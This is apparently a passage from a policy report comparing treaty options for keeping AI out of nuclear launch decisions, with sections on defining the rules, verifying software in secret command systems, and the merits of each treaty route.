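These proposals differ most in how much AI they would leave in place.

| Proposed rule | Who proposed it | What AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No automated final decision to launch | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Warn, advise and choose targets |
| No physical link from warning software to launch authority, and no AI choice of targets | Kimball | Warn, and analyse data for other purposes |
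| No "reckless integration" | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Anything that counts as careful |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | IPPNW | Nothing in command, though perhaps maintenance and training |

The narrowest rule is the easiest to define, because it can specify what a person must do without defining AI. A treaty might provide that no launch order takes effect until authorised people have approved it by a physical act. The Soviet Perimeter system, built to order retaliation after the leaders' deaths, might comply with that rule because a crew apparently still had to act. The treaty would therefore also have to require a person to decide when the leaders are dead and the crew may act, because otherwise software could transfer the authority to launch.

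The word "reckless" is much harder to apply. A government that has tested its warning software will say it has been careful, and its rivals cannot see the tests. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness, since it bans biological agents that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and whether a stock is legal therefore depends on its purpose. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered. The United States objected and proposed judging items by whether their design showed that they had no other use, or whether their makers intended them for biological warfare. Goldblat remarks that few items would meet those criteria. Hardly any software would either, because a program that recognises missile launches can also find forest fires.

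A complete firewall needs a boundary around nuclear command, but that boundary is disappearing because the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, as Kimball notes. A firewall would then have to cover many conventional systems or leave out much of the equipment that nuclear forces use. It would also require a definition of AI that distinguishes modern models from the tracking software that warning centres have used for decades, and it could remove programs that catch false alarms.

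The same program can also be more dangerous in one country than in another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command depend on a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements. A faulty warning, for instance, matters most in a state that plans to launch on warning. A single list of forbidden programs would therefore be too strict for some states and too lax for others. A treaty could instead let states use AI for warning only if they give up launching on warning. Su and colleagues think the danger of basing such launches on AI could create an opening for agreement, though they observe that states seem to be holding on more firmly to the option of launching on warning.

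### Checking software in secret systems

Arms inspectors have mostly counted objects. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered to hide their design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that nothing comparable exists for AI.

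Software is harder to inspect. Satellites can spot a state building a missile silo, but they can't detect it copying a program. Inspectors who receive a program can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with last year's. A matching fingerprint does not prove that the command post runs the same program, or that nobody will replace it after the visit. Even with a complete copy of an AI model, inspectors could not be sure how it would behave in a crisis, because researchers cannot yet explain a model's internal workings conclusively enough to satisfy other experts.

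The owner of a warning model also has a good reason to refuse inspection, because a rival who can study the model can look for signals that fool it. Counting covered warheads reveals no comparable weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* predicts that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and considers agreements to limit AI in nuclear weapons unlikely for that reason. Participants in the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* also thought robust verification looked impractical in the short term.

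These judgments are convincing for a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, but less convincing for a ban on automated launch, because inspectors could learn a good deal without reading the warning software.

*AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes marking the parts of a system that AI must not control as "verification zones" and inspecting only those. In a nuclear command post, the zone could be the launch consoles and the equipment that checks whether an order is genuine. Inspectors could trace the cables to confirm that warning data reaches a screen but not the launch equipment. They could also check whether a console needs keys or codes from two people. A coded lock alone is weaker evidence, because it doesn't check whether a person entered the code. Few governments would admit foreign inspectors to a working command post. They might offer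 a training copy instead, but the working post could have a cable that the copy lacks.

Governments could declare how many warning officers work on each shift, what they do and how they train. A state that had replaced these officers with software would struggle to produce a trained shift at short notice. But the presence of officers is weak evidence that they control the system. In Project Syndicate in 2023, ICAN's director cited the psychologist John Hawley, who found that people are "very poor" at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed.

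Foreign observers could watch an exercise in which the organisers insert a false alarm without telling the crew. They would see whether the officers consult a second source, how much time they have and whether anyone rejects the warning. But the crew might rehearse for the visit, and observers could learn its real reaction time, a secret that an enemy would value. Gryazin suggests a milder first step, in which states notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. European states already give notice of large conventional exercises under the Vienna Document.

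A state could publish a rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. It could also conduct fail-safe reviews, as the Rome declaration calls for, to test its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States has already done one. The Pugwash workshop suggested restricting "silent" software updates, which change a system without its users noticing. States could record every update in a sealed log and give each other only the log's digital fingerprint. After an incident, they could open the log and check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had rewritten it.

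None of these checks would reliably catch a government determined to cheat, so it matters how much it would gain by cheating. A secret automatic launcher would not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. It would only ensure retaliation after the leaders were dead. Secret AI that tracked an enemy's submarines or chose targets faster would be a real military advantage, and rivals would demand much stronger proof before agreeing to ban it. But the Soviet biological programme shows that a government may secretly pursue even a weapon that others consider nearly useless.

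### Comparing the possible treaties

| Design | Likely members | What it would newly forbid | Can drafters define it? | Can anyone check it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty, amended or reinterpreted | At most its present 75 parties | Clearly forbids supplying AI to another state's nuclear command | Yes, with a list of uses | Yes, through contracts and export licences | An amendment reopens the text |
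| Autonomous weapons treaty that includes nuclear delivery | Many non-nuclear states, few if any nuclear-armed ones | Nuclear weapons that select their own targets | With difficulty | Only in part | Makes a stalled negotiation harder |
| Ban on automated launch among nuclear-armed states | Up to seven of the nine | Removing people from the launch decision | Fairly well | In part, through physical separation | False reassurance |
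| One new treaty on everything | Much the same states as the nuclear ban treaty | Almost nothing for those states | Only by solving all the problems above | Only by solving all the problems above | Delays rules that states might accept sooner |

#### Using the nuclear ban treaty

Members of the nuclear ban treaty could check each other's compliance fairly easily, because each would be policing companies on its own territory, not foreign command posts. But the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and neither country has joined the treaty, so a rule for members would not bind the main suppliers.

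An agreed interpretation would be safer than an amendment, because a party to the nuclear ban treaty that rejected an AI amendment could claim that the existing ban on assistance permits sales of AI to nuclear forces. A similar concern arose in 1996, when Iran proposed amending the Biological Weapons Convention to ban the use of biological weapons explicitly, since the text bans only making and having them. Many states refused because they feared that others would reopen the rest of the treaty. Some also worried that any party that did not accept the amendment would seem to condone use. Goldblat thought that a joint declaration of what the treaty already meant would meet less resistance.

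#### Adding nuclear delivery to a treaty on autonomous weapons

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a practical near-term goal. They suggest it might have to cover every weapon able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Otherwise a state could evade the ban by calling a nuclear drone conventional. But covering them all would restrict conventional drones that air forces and navies want, making the ban much less popular. The drafters would also have to exclude ordinary ballistic missiles, which steer themselves after launch towards targets that people have chosen.

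In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. An international ban could start in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the CCW decides by consensus, so Russia, which is allegedly developing the Poseidon torpedo, can block any decision there. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably attract states that have no nuclear weapons to automate. It might also lose the support of Britain and France if it covered nuclear weapons, though they may still accept a treaty limited to conventional weapons.

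ICAN's director called a treaty on autonomous weapons a "necessary first step" but argued that regulation will never be enough and that all governments must join the nuclear ban treaty.

#### A ban on automated launch

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear use. Russia's position is less certain. Su and colleagues quote the commander of its missile forces, who said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. Israel could hardly sign without admitting that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, although this may mean a standing order to officers rather than a machine.

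Such a treaty would be largely preventive, since it would forbid almost nothing that governments are known to do today. Critics will consider this its main fault, but the ban on biological weapons was also largely preventive. Goldblat writes that it was meant less to remove an immediate danger than to stop scientific progress from making the weapons attractive. A government tempted by automated retaliation would have to break the new treaty or withdraw from it, rather than just drop a pledge.

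Reservations like those made to the Geneva Protocol would weaken such a rule. If each state reserved the right to automate once an enemy did, a rumour that one had done so could end the ban, and a state that had prepared the software could switch it on within hours. The biological and chemical conventions avoid this because each party promises "never under any circumstances" to do what they prohibit, whatever others do, as The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains. The nuclear ban treaty contains the same words. Nuclear-armed states would probably insist on at least a right to withdraw.

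A treaty on launch could also make people think governments had solved the problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired general Jack Shanahan, warns that the existing agreement on human launch decisions already draws attention away from the harder problem of AI in the rest of nuclear command. Kimball's broader version would address more of that problem, but rivals would want to verify his limit on targeting and could not.

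#### One treaty for everything

A single treaty has an advantage for disarmament because no government could cite the ban on AI as permission to keep nuclear weapons if the same text banned both. The best model would be Morocco's old compromise, adapted so that the rule on AI takes effect at once and states eliminate nuclear weapons after a fixed period.

The nuclear-armed states would still have to accept the whole package, and nothing suggests that they want a rule on AI enough to promise to disarm by a set date. States without nuclear weapons could join, but the nuclear ban treaty already gives them nearly everything the new one would. They also lack the leverage to insist that one treaty cover both issues. In 1971 the non-aligned countries could not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and today the nuclear-armed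 states could agree on AI among themselves.

One treaty could therefore cover both subjects, but it probably wouldn't bind the states whose conduct it most needs to change. Separate agreements have a better chance, since neither group of states would have to wait for the other. At their next meeting, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty could adopt an interpretation of how it applies to AI, while some nuclear-armed states negotiated a ban on automated launch.

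A ban on automated launch could still include a commitment to disarmament. Besides Article IX, the Biological Weapons Convention required a conference five years after it took effect to review progress in negotiations for a chemical weapons ban. Non-nuclear states could ask for a similar conference on nuclear disarmament in return for endorsing a launch treaty. Nuclear-armed states might agree, since the conference would set a date for discussing disarmament without setting a deadline for achieving it.
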